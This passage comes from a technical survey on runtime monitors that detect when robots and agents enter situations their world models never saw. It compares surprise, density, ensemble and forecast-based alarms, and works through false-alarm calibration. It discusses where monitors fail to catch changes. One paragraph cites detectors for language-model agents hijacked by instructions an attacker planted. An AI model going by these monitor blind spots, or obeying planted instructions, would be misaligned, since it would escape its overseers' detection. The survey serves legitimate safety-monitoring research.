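| Boxing (Atari) | the two boxers swapped places | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 |
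| Grid world | every movement reversed | ≤ 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Grid world | lava appeared around the goal | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Quadruped | shins grew longer | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| Walker | slight noise in the images | 17.6 | 0.57 |
| Boxing (Atari) | one arm stopped working | 52.6 | 0.71 |
| Quadruped | joint damping rose slightly | 89.8 | 0.51 |
| Quadruped | joint damping rose further | 112.9 | 0.51 |

Invisible cars and swapped boxers contradict the model's prediction immediately. A reversed movement does too, although each image looks normal on its own. The slipping needle in the surgical study similarly showed up in the transitions between images. Extra damping in the quadruped's joints, however, changes each movement only slightly. Because the model also corrects its latent state after every image, these small errors may never build up into a large surprise.

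In the damping tests, surprise barely distinguished the altered body from the normal one (AUROC about 0.51), so no other threshold would have helped much. The other two methods did no better, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.49. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 1% of steps would take about 100 steps to raise its first alarm, so the delays of 90 and 113 steps could be little more than chance.

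The study measures all these delays from when the novelty first becomes observable, which is when the lava comes into the agent's view or when the agent first tries to use the broken arm. A perfect score is zero, so the study can't show whether surprise gives any advance warning.

Detection speed also depends on the type of world model. On Freeway, a world model built on a transformer instead of a recurrent network took 3 to 13 steps to detect the changes. Zollicoffer and colleagues link this delay to game states that were rarely sampled in training. They also tested whether the agent's indecision would reveal a novelty, but found only a weak relationship between surprise and the randomness of the agent's choices, so an agent can act just as decisively when its world model has stopped predicting well.

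### Gaps in the records and faulty sensors

The FakeGoal experiment, in which the goal is disabled, shows that surprise depends on where the agent went in training. Zollicoffer and colleagues counted a step as novel only if it involved the fake goal. By that standard, the KL method had an accuracy of 0.49, PP-Mare 0.46 and RIQN 0.21. The first alarm most often came as the agent crossed from left to right, probably because its limited view showed nothing beyond the open door.

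The rise to 0.91 after training from both sides of the map required no change to the score or the limit. An engineer with only old traces can't train this way, because it requires new runs.

Broken sensors also cause surprise. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) found that surprise grows with the amount of noise in an observation, and they use it to reject bad input. An agent with a single sensor ignores a badly corrupted image and acts on the predicted state. An agent with several sensors searches for the subset whose combined input is least surprising and acts on that. They trained the world model with sensors randomly missing so that a missing sensor alone would not be surprising. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the agent kept earning high rewards as up to five sensors failed, although at least one sensor always worked.

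This works well when the surprising input is noise, but a rule that prefers the least surprising sensors could also discard the ones that show a child running into the road. The tests injected only sensor faults, such as glare, occlusion and delay, so they don't show how often this would happen. If several independent sensors become surprising at once, the cause is more likely a change in the world, and raising an alarm would be safer than rejecting the input.

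### Randomness and ignorance

Some surprising events are random but ordinary. Suppose a visitor rings the doorbell at 18:03 on half of all evenings. A world model that has learned this frequency exactly will predict a ring with 50% probability, so the surprise is one bit whether or not the bell rings. More traces would not reduce this uncertainty, which is called *aleatoric*. *Epistemic* uncertainty, the kind that marks an unseen region, comes from a lack of data and shrinks as traces accumulate.

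To separate the two, researchers train an *ensemble*, a set of models that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Where there are plenty of data, the models should converge on the same prediction, even if that prediction is "50%". Where there are none, nothing makes them agree. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, measure the disagreement between $K$ models as

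$$D(z_t, a_t) = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(f_k), \qquad H(f) = -\log_2 \sum_{z} f(z)^2$$

where $f_k$ is model $k$'s prediction for the next latent state after action $a_t$. (For continuous states the sum becomes an integral.) The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty within each model.

| Predictions of two models | Uncertainty of the average | Uncertainty within each model | Disagreement |
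|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 1 bit | 0.03 bits | 0.97 bits |

A monitor that used only the averaged prediction would treat these cases alike. A monitor can also compute the disagreement $D(z_t, a_t)$ before the agent acts, because it requires only the current state and a proposed action, whereas surprise requires the next observation.

### Testing an action in advance

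A density model gives no warning about the cellar door until the agent opens it. An ensemble of models can warn beforehand, because no trace includes opening the door and the models will probably make different predictions about what follows.

To warn earlier, the monitor can feed each predicted state back into the world model with the next planned action, which produces an *imagined rollout*. If the agent is in the kitchen and plans to fetch a jar from the cellar, the monitor can test every step of the plan before the agent sets off.

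A monitor that has only traces may not have access to the agent's plan. It could predict the agent's actions from past behavior, but if the agent has never opened a particular door, it will walk past that door in the predicted rollout too. The monitor can then forecast entry into an unseen region only if the agent's usual actions lead there.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, use imagined rollouts to keep a robot's plans close to the training data. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a latent state and then reconstructs it, on states from the same images as the world model. States unlike those images should be hard to reconstruct. The planner gives each candidate plan a cost

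$$L = L_g + w \sum_i L_r^{z_i}$$

where $L_g$ is the distance between the final predicted state and the goal, $L_r^{z_i}$ is the reconstruction error of each predicted state, and $w$ is a weight. Plans that pass through unfamiliar states become more expensive.

Training used small sets of random movements, and testing covered three simulated tasks with five scenes each. The error is the Chamfer distance, which measures how far the particles in the final scene are from their goal positions.

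| Task | Error without the novelty cost | Error with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing small particles | 0.391 | 0.362 | 7% |
| Pushing a rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 27% |
| Moving a cloth | 9.228 | 5.372 | 42% |

These results use the best weight for each task. A weight of 0.25 also helped on all three tasks, but a weight of 0.125 made results on the particle task slightly worse than with no novelty cost. The experiment measures plan quality and includes no alarms, so it gives no lead times or false-alarm rates.

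Scoring only the predicted state can also fail badly. Seo and colleagues show this with a world model whose training data never included a car entering a certain hazard. When they had the model simulate the car driving in, the simulated car jumped to a safe place. A test of that final state would accept it because it looks familiar. Only the transition was strange, so their disagreement score also depends on the action.

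### Filters that avoid unfamiliar transitions

Seo and colleagues built this score into UNISafe, a *safety filter*. A safety filter checks each action that a robot's controller proposes and replaces it with a backup action if the proposal would lead to trouble. UNISafe counts two things as trouble, known failures and transitions on which the ensemble disagrees too much:

$$\ell(z, u) = \min\{\ell_{\text{known}}(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

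Here $u$ is the disagreement, $\epsilon$ is its threshold, $\kappa$ is a positive constant, and $\ell_{\text{known}}$ is negative in states that resemble labeled failures. A negative $\ell$ therefore means that the state resembles a labeled failure or that the disagreement exceeds its threshold. Conformal calibration on held-out runs sets $\epsilon$.

The filter also has to look further ahead, because a robot may be heading for trouble that it can no longer avoid. A reinforcement-learning program practices inside imagined rollouts and learns a value for each state. Apart from a discount factor, this value satisfies

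$$V(z, u) = \min\Big\{\ell(z, u),\; \max_{a} V(z', u')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ and $u'$ are the next state and disagreement after action $a$. The value is negative if even the best sequence of actions leads to trouble at some point.

#### A car and a region it never entered

One test comes very close to learning from healthy traces alone. Seo and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of a simulated car that never went more than 0.6 meters from a center line, and then declared everything beyond that distance a failure. The training data contained no examples of failure. They compared several ways to score unfamiliarity:

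| Score | Unsafe states recognized | Safe states recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 95% | 93% |
| Variance between the models' average predictions | 97% | 88% |
| Density of state and action | 87% | 98% |
| Density of the predicted state alone | 56% | 99% |

"Unsafe" here includes states from which the car can no longer turn away in time. The car moves at 1 meter per second and turns at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 1/1.25, or 0.8 meters. If the car is heading straight for the boundary, it must start turning at least 0.8 meters away. An accurate filter therefore has to intervene at least 0.8 seconds before the car would enter the unseen region.

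That is a warning before entry, learned without any examples from the unfamiliar region. But the conditions were favorable, because the unfamiliar region and the dangerous region were identical by design, and the car's physics made entry predictable from its position and direction. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. When Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3, the filter identified only 43% of unsafe states.

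#### Blocks and towers

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
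| known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| known failures and variance between models | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter trained only on successful runs cut failures by about a third. Adding labeled failures and the disagreement score cut them by half, but the filter then replaced more than a third of the robot's actions. Using variance gave slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Variance doesn't separate randomness from ignorance, which matters more here than in the simple car simulation.

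Seo and colleagues trained UNISafe on 720 runs of a real robot playing Jenga, 90 of which were failures. When they replayed 50 sequences of actions that had knocked the tower over, fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with a filter for known failures only. To cover situations the filter itself can't handle, they added a rule that the robot stops and a person takes over if the ensemble's predictions disagree even about the backup action. The robot continued when one block had a new color, but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images.

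### Can a forecast work where the data run out?

An obvious objection is that a world model is least reliable where its forecasts matter most. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar maze that the model redraws with the walls of a maze from its training data. Every later prediction is then about the wrong maze, even if it looks plausible.

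The monitor can warn without a correct forecast because it only needs to detect that the forecast has become unreliable. Disagreement among predictions can signal this. Hansen and Wang trained a large world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated in situations with little training data. Three warning signals that needed no labels each had a correlation of about 0.80 with the actual error of imagined rollouts. One of them measures how much the predictions vary when the model starts from different random noise. The correlations come from new sequences of familiar tasks, so they are weaker evidence about entirely unfamiliar ones.

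Disagreement is a less reliable warning in long rollouts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) had Dreamer-style models predict 50 steps ahead on four simulated tasks, then carried out the same actions in the simulator. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level of familiar rollouts, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predicted body had drifted back toward movements common in the training data, so a monitor that checked disagreement only at the end of the rollout would miss the growing error.

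UNISafe partly avoids this problem because its value takes the minimum over time, so one moment of strong disagreement counts even if the rollout later looks familiar. This doesn't help when disagreement is never strong. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement stayed low throughout rollouts that began in familiar states, even as errors built up.

The models in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction from the first step. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed into an obstacle. The models predict from the latent state and the action, and a slippery road changes the outcome without making either input look unusual. The gas fault in the kitchen is similar, because nothing in the earlier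 observations or the planned actions would make the models disagree.

The prediction error, which is closely related to surprise, did rise in the slippery zone. Cao and Bansal use recent errors to draw a region of plausible states around each new prediction, and their filter evaluates an action by the worst state in that region. Larger recent errors therefore make the filter more cautious. In their example, the warning came after the car had entered the unfamiliar zone but early enough for it to steer away from the obstacle. Cao and Bansal call the method reactive.

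They also compared the filters in 480 runs in which a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. When they jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many failures. When they fed the world model old camera images, the best of the earlier filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. In a simulated task where they delayed the images or changed the world model's time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it treated so many states as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled.

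Other recent methods are meant to make the forecasts more robust. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's penalty for disagreement and considers plausible alternatives to each predicted state. *MEND* (2026) scores predicted states without labels, locates the part of the image where the prediction looks wrong, and can move that part back toward valid states. A monitor that used this correction would have to record the alarm before correcting the state, because the corrected state would look more familiar.

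Neither approach can recover information that the encoder has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe situation can share one latent state, in which case a filter must treat them alike. The predictions can then be accurate and the ensemble members can agree even when the situation is unsafe, such as when a pot is burning.

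## On the same run, when would each approach raise the alarm?

The studies so far timed their alarms on different systems and from different starting points, so their results are hard to compare. An invented example, small enough to work out every alarm by hand, allows a direct comparison.

A robot patrols a corridor of ten cells at one cell per second. On each of 98 recorded patrols, it drove from cell 1 to cell 6, waited there for a second and drove back. The traces list the robot's position and its command ("out", "wait" or "back"). They contain 196 seconds in each of cells 1 to 6 and none in cells 7 to 10. A staircase leading down begins at cell 9.

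A new command sends the robot straight ahead. It is in cell 1 at second 1, cell 2 at second 2, and so on. It enters the unseen region at second 7 and drives onto the stairs at second 9.

### Five monitors in one corridor

The simplest monitor keeps a table of visit counts for each cell. Cell 7 has a count of zero, so the alarm sounds on entry at second 7, two seconds before the stairs.

A forecast from the recorded transitions doesn't provide a useful earlier warning while the robot is still in cell 6. The robot left that cell 98 times and always went back to cell 5. If cells 5 and 7 are the two permitted successors, add-one smoothing gives cell 7 a probability of $(0+1)/(98+2)$, or 0.01. The model therefore predicts that the robot will turn back, and it gives the same 1% on every ordinary patrol. Calculating the chance of *ever* reaching cell 7, as ProbGuard does for unsafe states, doesn't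 help either. For a robot that patrols without end, that chance is 100% from every cell, because the simulated robot eventually takes the 1% exit.

Suppose the engineer's density model is a normal distribution fitted to the recorded positions, with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.71. The alarm sounds when a position is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, a level that only 1% of the distribution exceeds.

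| Cell | Standard deviations above the mean | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.46 | no |
| 7 | 2.05 | no |
| 8 | 2.63 | yes |

This alarm comes one second after entry because the fitted curve tails off gradually, while the real positions stop at cell 6. The engineer could use held-out patrols to calibrate the threshold. No patrol scores above 1.46, so lowering the threshold to that level would raise the alarm in cell 7. But a threshold low enough to raise the alarm in cell 6 would also raise it on every ordinary patrol.

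One-step surprise raises the alarm last. A world model that has learned that "out" moves the robot by one cell correctly predicts its arrival in cell 7, and then in cell 8. On the first stair, the robot lurches forward by 1.3 cells instead of one. If the model's prediction errors normally have a standard deviation of 0.05 cells, this is six standard deviations too far. Surprise then rises by $6^2/(2\ln 2)$, or about 26 bits, but the robot is already falling.

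Cell 7 is new but not surprising, like the kitchen under the green bulb. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) measure novelty by how often a state has occurred. By that measure, cell 7 scores 10.2 bits and cell 6 only 2.6. They also tested events that were surprising but not new. After 12 volunteers had learned their way through a maze of images, they swapped two of the images, so that familiar pictures appeared in unexpected places.

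As Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) explain in *Novelty or Surprise?*, detecting novelty requires a comparison with memory, and detecting surprise requires a comparison with a prediction. A surprise-based monitor can therefore raise the alarm later when its world model is better. A model that had only memorized the moves between cells would fail to predict cell 7 and produce surprise on entry. A model that has learned how the robot moves produces surprise two seconds later.

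The last monitor reads the robot's next three planned commands, predicts where they lead, and scores the predicted position with the same normal density. When the robot is in cell 4, the monitor predicts cell 7, and the score is below the threshold. When the robot is in cell 5, the monitor predicts cell 8, and the alarm sounds two seconds before entry. On an ordinary patrol the plan includes turning back, so the predicted position never passes cell 6 and no alarm sounds.

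| Monitor | Alarm in cell | Relative to entry | Relative to the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of planned commands | 5 | 2 s before | 4 s before |
| Table of visited cells | 7 | at entry | 2 s before |
| Normal density | 8 | 1 s after | 1 s before |
| One-step surprise | 9 | 2 s after | at the stairs |
| Transition forecast | no useful alarm before entry | – | – |

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls a monitor retrospective if it uses only past measurements and predictive if it also forecasts the system's behavior. The transition forecast is predictive too, so forecasting alone isn't enough to warn early. The successful monitor had the plan, and before cell 6 only the plan distinguished this run from a patrol.

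### Changing the corridor

Suppose only two of the 98 patrols reached cell 6, and the others waited and turned back in cell 5. The traces now contain only four seconds in cell 6. A table that flags any cell with fewer than ten recorded seconds raises the alarm there, one second before entry, but it also raises a false alarm on about 2% of patrols. The normal density becomes narrower, with a mean of 3.01 and a standard deviation of 1.42, so its alarm moves from cell 8 to cell 7. The planned forecast's alarm moves with it, from cell 5 to cell 4.

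The transition forecast changes most. With only two recorded departures from cell 6, the smoothed probability of going on to cell 7 is $1/(2+2)$, or 25%. It has risen because there is less evidence, not because the robot is more likely to go there. Even so, a monitor with a 20% threshold would give a correct warning in cell 6. Surprise stays the same because the robot's motion still changes only at the stairs.

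#### An unknown plan

A monitor that can't read the plan has to predict the next commands. If it predicts them from past behavior, it again expects the robot to turn around. If it assumes the robot will keep going straight, it raises an alarm in cell 5, but it also raises one on all 98 ordinary patrols.

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, avoid the guess by running the robot's own control policy inside a world model. Their monitor simulates 200 futures of ten steps each, measures how far the predicted states are from the nearest states in human demonstrations, and averages over the futures. This works only if the simulated policy is the one that controls the robot. If the corridor monitor drew 200 futures from the patrol statistics, only about two would go from cell 6 to cell 7 at the next step. The average distance from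 a visited cell would be 0.01 cells, far too small to trigger an alarm at any sensible threshold.

A monitor can still gain one second by checking each command as the robot issues it. The traces include cell 6 and the command "out", but never "out" in cell 6, so the alarm can sound at second 6, while the robot is moving to cell 7. For the same reason, a density over states and actions detected far more danger in Seo and colleagues' car test than a density over predicted states did.

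#### A missing floor panel

Now suppose someone removes the floor panel in cell 4. The robot's position is still as familiar as any on record and near the middle of the normal distribution, and its planned commands lead to familiar cells. Only the surprise-based approach raises the alarm, and it does so as the robot falls.

Ensemble disagreement also missed a similar change, the slippery zone tested by Cao and Bansal, and so did the signal from another safety filter, ACoFi. ACoFi computes a score by comparing its estimate of safety with its own training target. Because the estimate and the target came from the same outdated world model, the score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. To detect this kind of change, the monitor must compare a prediction with what actually happened.

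A camera that showed the hole from cell 2 would change the result. The robot would have an approach path, and a density over images might raise the alarm two seconds before the fall. The table shows the cell where each alarm sounds.

| Monitor | Original corridor | Cell 6 rarely visited | Plan unknown | Panel missing in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of cells, minimum ten seconds | 7 | 6 | 7 | none |
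| Transition forecast, threshold 20% | none before entry | 6 | none before entry | none |
| Normal density | 8 | 7 | 8 | none |
| One-step surprise | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Forecast of planned commands | 5 | 4 | unavailable | none |

### Conditions for a warning before entry

An early warning is possible only if something observable first sets the run apart from an ordinary one, such as a gradual approach through situations that are rare in the traces, or a plan that leads to situations the traces don't cover. UNISafe therefore assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs during operation.

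Physics might seem to offer another source of warning. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, point out that a density model ignores where a system is heading, so it can approve an action that leads inevitably to unfamiliar states. Their alternative scores a state $s_0$ and action $a_0$ by the least familiar moment on the best available path:

$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\ldots}\ \max_{t \geq 0}\ \big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

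Here $P$ is the density of the recorded states and actions. A high $G$ means that even the best sequence of actions passes through unfamiliar states or actions. In cell 5, $G$ is still low because the robot *can* turn back in cell 6. It becomes high only when the robot issues "out" in cell 6. The method helps a controller keep a familiar path available, but it doesn't predict whether the robot will take that path.

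Complete traces also limit how often such a warning can come from physics. If a recorded robot had ever been unable to avoid cell 7, its trace would include cell 7. The exceptions are recordings that stopped early and physical conditions that have since changed. Seo and colleagues' filter turned the car away before it crossed the line, but the car may already have been in a combination of position and direction that no trace contained.

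#### A forecast that holds up to the boundary

Small prediction errors can use up the lead time. If the world model underestimates the robot's speed as 0.8 cells per second, it predicts position 7.4 from cell 5. That is just short of the density threshold at 7.48, so the alarm comes one second later, in cell 6. Jing and Boularias note that each prediction error feeds into the next prediction. Planners often respond by carrying out a few actions and then forecasting again from the new observation, but this doesn't make the distant part of a forecast reliable.

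A larger error would prevent the warning altogether. In every trace, a robot in cell 6 soon returned to cell 5, so a world model could learn to predict the return whatever the command. Hansen and Wang call this an action-marginalized hallucination, and they test for it by shuffling the commands and checking whether the prediction error changes. If the error hardly changes, the model isn't using the commands, and its forecast of the plan is useless.

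The type of model also matters. After an unfamiliar start, the Dreamer-style models that Berger and colleagues tested drifted back to familiar movements, while a model that predicted body positions directly became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high. This comparison used selected rollouts, but it suggests that obviously wrong predictions can be more useful to a monitor than plausible ones.

#### A measure of where the data end

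A forecast becomes a warning only if the monitor can tell that the predicted situation lies outside the records. *MOReL* (2020), a method for training agents on recorded data, divides pairs of state and action into known and unknown ones and stops an imagined rollout when it reaches an unknown pair. If the corridor monitor used a count of recorded pairs to tell them apart, a three-step forecast from cell 4 would stop at its third command, "out" in cell 6. The alarm would sound three seconds before entry, one second earlier than with the normal density. The count would also need no predictions about the unseen cells, whereas the normal density needs a correct prediction of cell 8.

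Disagreement within an ensemble would be a poor substitute here, because the models' predictions need not diverge where the records end. Every model could have learned that "out" moves the robot by one cell, and they would then agree about cells 7, 8 and 9.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that uses disagreement between models to choose where to explore. It searches imagined rollouts for places where it can expect to learn something, whereas earlier exploring agents calculated how novel a place was after reaching it. A monitor can use the same calculation to avoid such places instead, but neither the agent nor the monitor would single out cell 7 if all the models agreed about it.

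### The approaches compared

Forecasting gains less time with real robot controllers than the corridor example suggests. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared two monitors on the same runs of simulated manipulation tasks. One scored the current camera image, and the other scored a prediction of what the robot's proposed actions would lead to. In failed runs with the OpenVLA controller, the first alarm came on average 45.0% of the way through with the current image and 40.6% with the prediction. With another controller, π0, the figures were 46.6% and 46.1%. These averages count missed failures as 100%.

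The gain with OpenVLA is about as large as the variation between training runs, and the gain with π0 is much smaller than that variation. Both monitors also learned from labeled failures, and neither was timed against entry into an unseen region. Raising an alarm when either monitor crossed its threshold lowered the averages to 32.6% and 39.5%, so the two often raised alarms on different runs or at different times.

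*Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) also combines two kinds of warning. Its system forecasts whether a car will leave the conditions it was designed for, and warns the driver if the probability exceeds a threshold, with a critical warning at a higher threshold. If the forecast misses a change in conditions, the change itself can trigger a separate warning. However, the limits of those conditions come from the car's specification, and a monitor with only traces would have to estimate them.

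| Approach | Data needed | Earliest alarm | Characteristic miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of visited states | traces and a choice of states | on entry, or just before if the edge is thinly covered | a new danger in a familiar state |
| Transition forecast | traces in which similar runs reached the event | several steps before entry | the first departure from a habit |
| Density model | recorded observations and a threshold | when coverage becomes thin | an abrupt entry from a well-covered situation |
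| One-step surprise | sequences of observations and actions | when an outcome differs from the prediction | a new place where everything moves as before |
| Scored forecast of a plan | the same sequences, the planned actions and a measure of where the data end | up to the length of the forecast before entry | a change that neither the plan nor the current observation reveals |

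## How many alarms would be false, and which dangers would raise none?

In the corridor, every ordinary patrol reached the same peak score, so a threshold was easy to find. Peak scores vary across real runs, so the next ordinary run may exceed a threshold set at the highest score so far. Conformal calibration limits how often that happens, but the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on how rare danger is. Some dangers look so ordinary that no threshold would catch them.

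### From 19 runs to a threshold

Conformal calibration sorts the peak scores of $N$ held-out familiar runs from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the peak in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the target false-alarm rate per run. With 19 runs and a target of 5%, the position is $\lceil 20 \times 0.95 \rceil = 19$, so Huang and colleagues used the highest of 19 peaks in the surgical study. If a new familiar run and these 19 all come from the same source, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak. The new run triggers an alarm only if its peak is the highest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however the scores are distributed.

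The "+1" in the formula counts the new run. With 20 calibration runs, the correct threshold is the 20th peak. Without the "+1", the formula would give the 19th, and a new run would exceed it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits the correction and so treats its false-alarm level as approximate. With fewer than 19 runs, a 5% target cannot be met because the formula gives a position past the end of the list.

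The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineer might have collected. A particular set can happen to have low peaks, which makes false alarms more common. The actual false-alarm rate exceeds $r$ with probability $(1-r)^{19}$, so there is a 38% chance that it is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment with simulated robot arms on 14 splits of the data. On familiar tasks, thresholds based on peak scores met their false-alarm target in only 57–71% of the splits. Their own monitor uses a stricter method, Learn-then-Test, which accepts a threshold only if it meets the target with 90% confidence. It found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 splits, depending on the target, and met the target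 in all the others. The method also guarantees that the monitor catches a minimum share of failures early, but this requires labeled failures.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The calculation assumes that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order, so the new run could just as well have been any of the other 19. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists things that break this assumption in practice, including a changed environment, different operator behavior, worn hardware and drifting sensors. On unfamiliar tasks, the peak-score thresholds in Podolinsky and colleagues' experiments met their false-alarm target at most 21% of the time, while Learn-then-Test did so 40–86% of the time.

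An engineer can recalibrate the threshold on recent runs, but this can hide a slow change. If the household agent leaves a lit stove for a little longer each week and the engineer recalibrates weekly, the threshold will rise along with the absences.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the monitor catches unfamiliar runs. A monitor that gave every run a random score would satisfy it, flagging 5% of familiar runs and 5% of dangerous ones. The monitor is meant to catch runs that enter unseen regions, but the guarantee usually doesn't apply to them because they aren't exchangeable with the calibration runs.

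### Testing at every step

A monitor that checks the score at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Calibrating on peak scores accounts for this, because a run triggers an alarm exactly when its peak exceeds the threshold, so the 5% bound covers the whole run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* states that the bound holds only for new runs up to the maximum length used in calibration. If deployed runs are four times as long and their four quarters behave independently, the false-alarm rate could rise to $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%.

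Running several monitors side by side can also raise the false-alarm rate. If a table of states, a density model and a surprise score each flag 5% of familiar runs, together they may flag up to 15%. To keep the total at or below 5%, the engineer can limit each monitor to a third of that, or 1 in 60, which takes at least 59 calibration runs instead of 19.

A single threshold for the whole run can also be too lenient at some moments. Suppose that scores are usually about 8 at the stove, where steam blurs the picture, and about 2 on the way to the porch. A constant threshold has to be above 8, so it would ignore a score of 6 on the porch. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* calls the constant threshold simple but conservative and describes a time-varying alternative, which FAIL-Detect also uses:

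$$\eta_t = \mu_t + c\,s_t$$

$\mu_t$ is the average score at step $t$ in one half of the calibration runs, and $s_t$ sets how much variation to allow at that step. For each run in the other half, the engineer finds the largest value of $(\text{score} - \mu_t)/s_t$, then chooses $c$ from these values by the same ranking rule as before. Each run still contributes only one number, so the bound still covers the whole run. If $s_t = 1$ and $c = 1.5$, the threshold is 9.5 at the stove and 3.5 on the way to the porch. This method works badly if runs proceed at different speeds, because step 40 of a slow run may correspond to step 25 of the others.

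### When danger is rare

Suppose that 10 runs out of 10,000 enter a dangerous unseen region. A monitor catches 9 of them and falsely flags 5% of the remaining 9,990, or about 500 runs. Only 9 of its roughly 509 alarms are right, which is 1.8%. The share of alarms that are right is called *precision*, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

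where $\pi$ is the share of runs that are dangerous, TPR is the share of dangerous runs that the monitor flags, and FPR is its false-alarm rate.

Published tests rarely show this effect because danger is so common in them. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of monitors for language-model agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They also trained a detector on labeled traces to find agents that had followed instructions planted by an attacker. Its AUROC was 0.879, and at the threshold they chose, it caught 77.1% of the attacked runs and flagged 19.2% of the others. The table shows the formula's results for this detector and for the invented monitor above.

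| Share of runs that are dangerous | Precision, invented monitor | Precision, Abbasi and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 80% |
| 10% | 67% | 31% |
| 2% | 27% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

An engineer who has only traces can estimate the false-alarm rate but not the share of dangers that the monitor catches, so they can't calculate its precision, though they can put an upper limit on it. If 1,000 runs contained no violation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the violation rate. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, even a monitor that caught every violation would then have a precision of at most about 6%.

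Half the alarms in the 10,000-run example would be right only if the false-alarm rate fell to 9 in 9,990, or 0.09%. Conformal calibration at that level requires at least 1,109 familiar runs, and at the higher threshold the monitor would probably miss some of the nine dangers it now catches.

A precision of 1.8% can still be useful, because a reviewer will find one dangerous run in every 57 flagged runs, compared with one in every 1,000 runs chosen at random. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using their monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace it.

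### Harmless novelty

Some false alarms come from ordinary runs that happen to score high. Others come from things that are new but harmless, and the conformal bound doesn't limit those. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding all tool names from their detector, so that every tool looked new. The false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%, although the agents' behavior hadn't changed. With the names visible, the detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of harmless runs that resembled attacks.

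Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, try to remove such alarms with a second model. Their system, FIDeL, monitors a robot's camera images as follows:

1. It divides the images from a few dozen expert demonstrations into patches. For each patch and time step, it stores the average visual features and how much they vary.
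2. It compares each new image with every stored time step and calculates the cheapest way to match the two sets of patches, a technique known as optimal transport. The lowest cost is the anomaly score. The best-matching time step also shows how far the task has progressed, so the system can allow for slow runs.
3. Conformal calibration sets a separate threshold for each patch at each time step. An image counts as anomalous if more than a chosen share of its patches exceed their thresholds.
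4. For each anomalous image, a vision-language model (Qwen 2.5-7B) receives a description of the task, the matching image from a demonstration, the new image, and a heatmap of the suspicious patches. It decides whether the anomaly is a failure or harmless.

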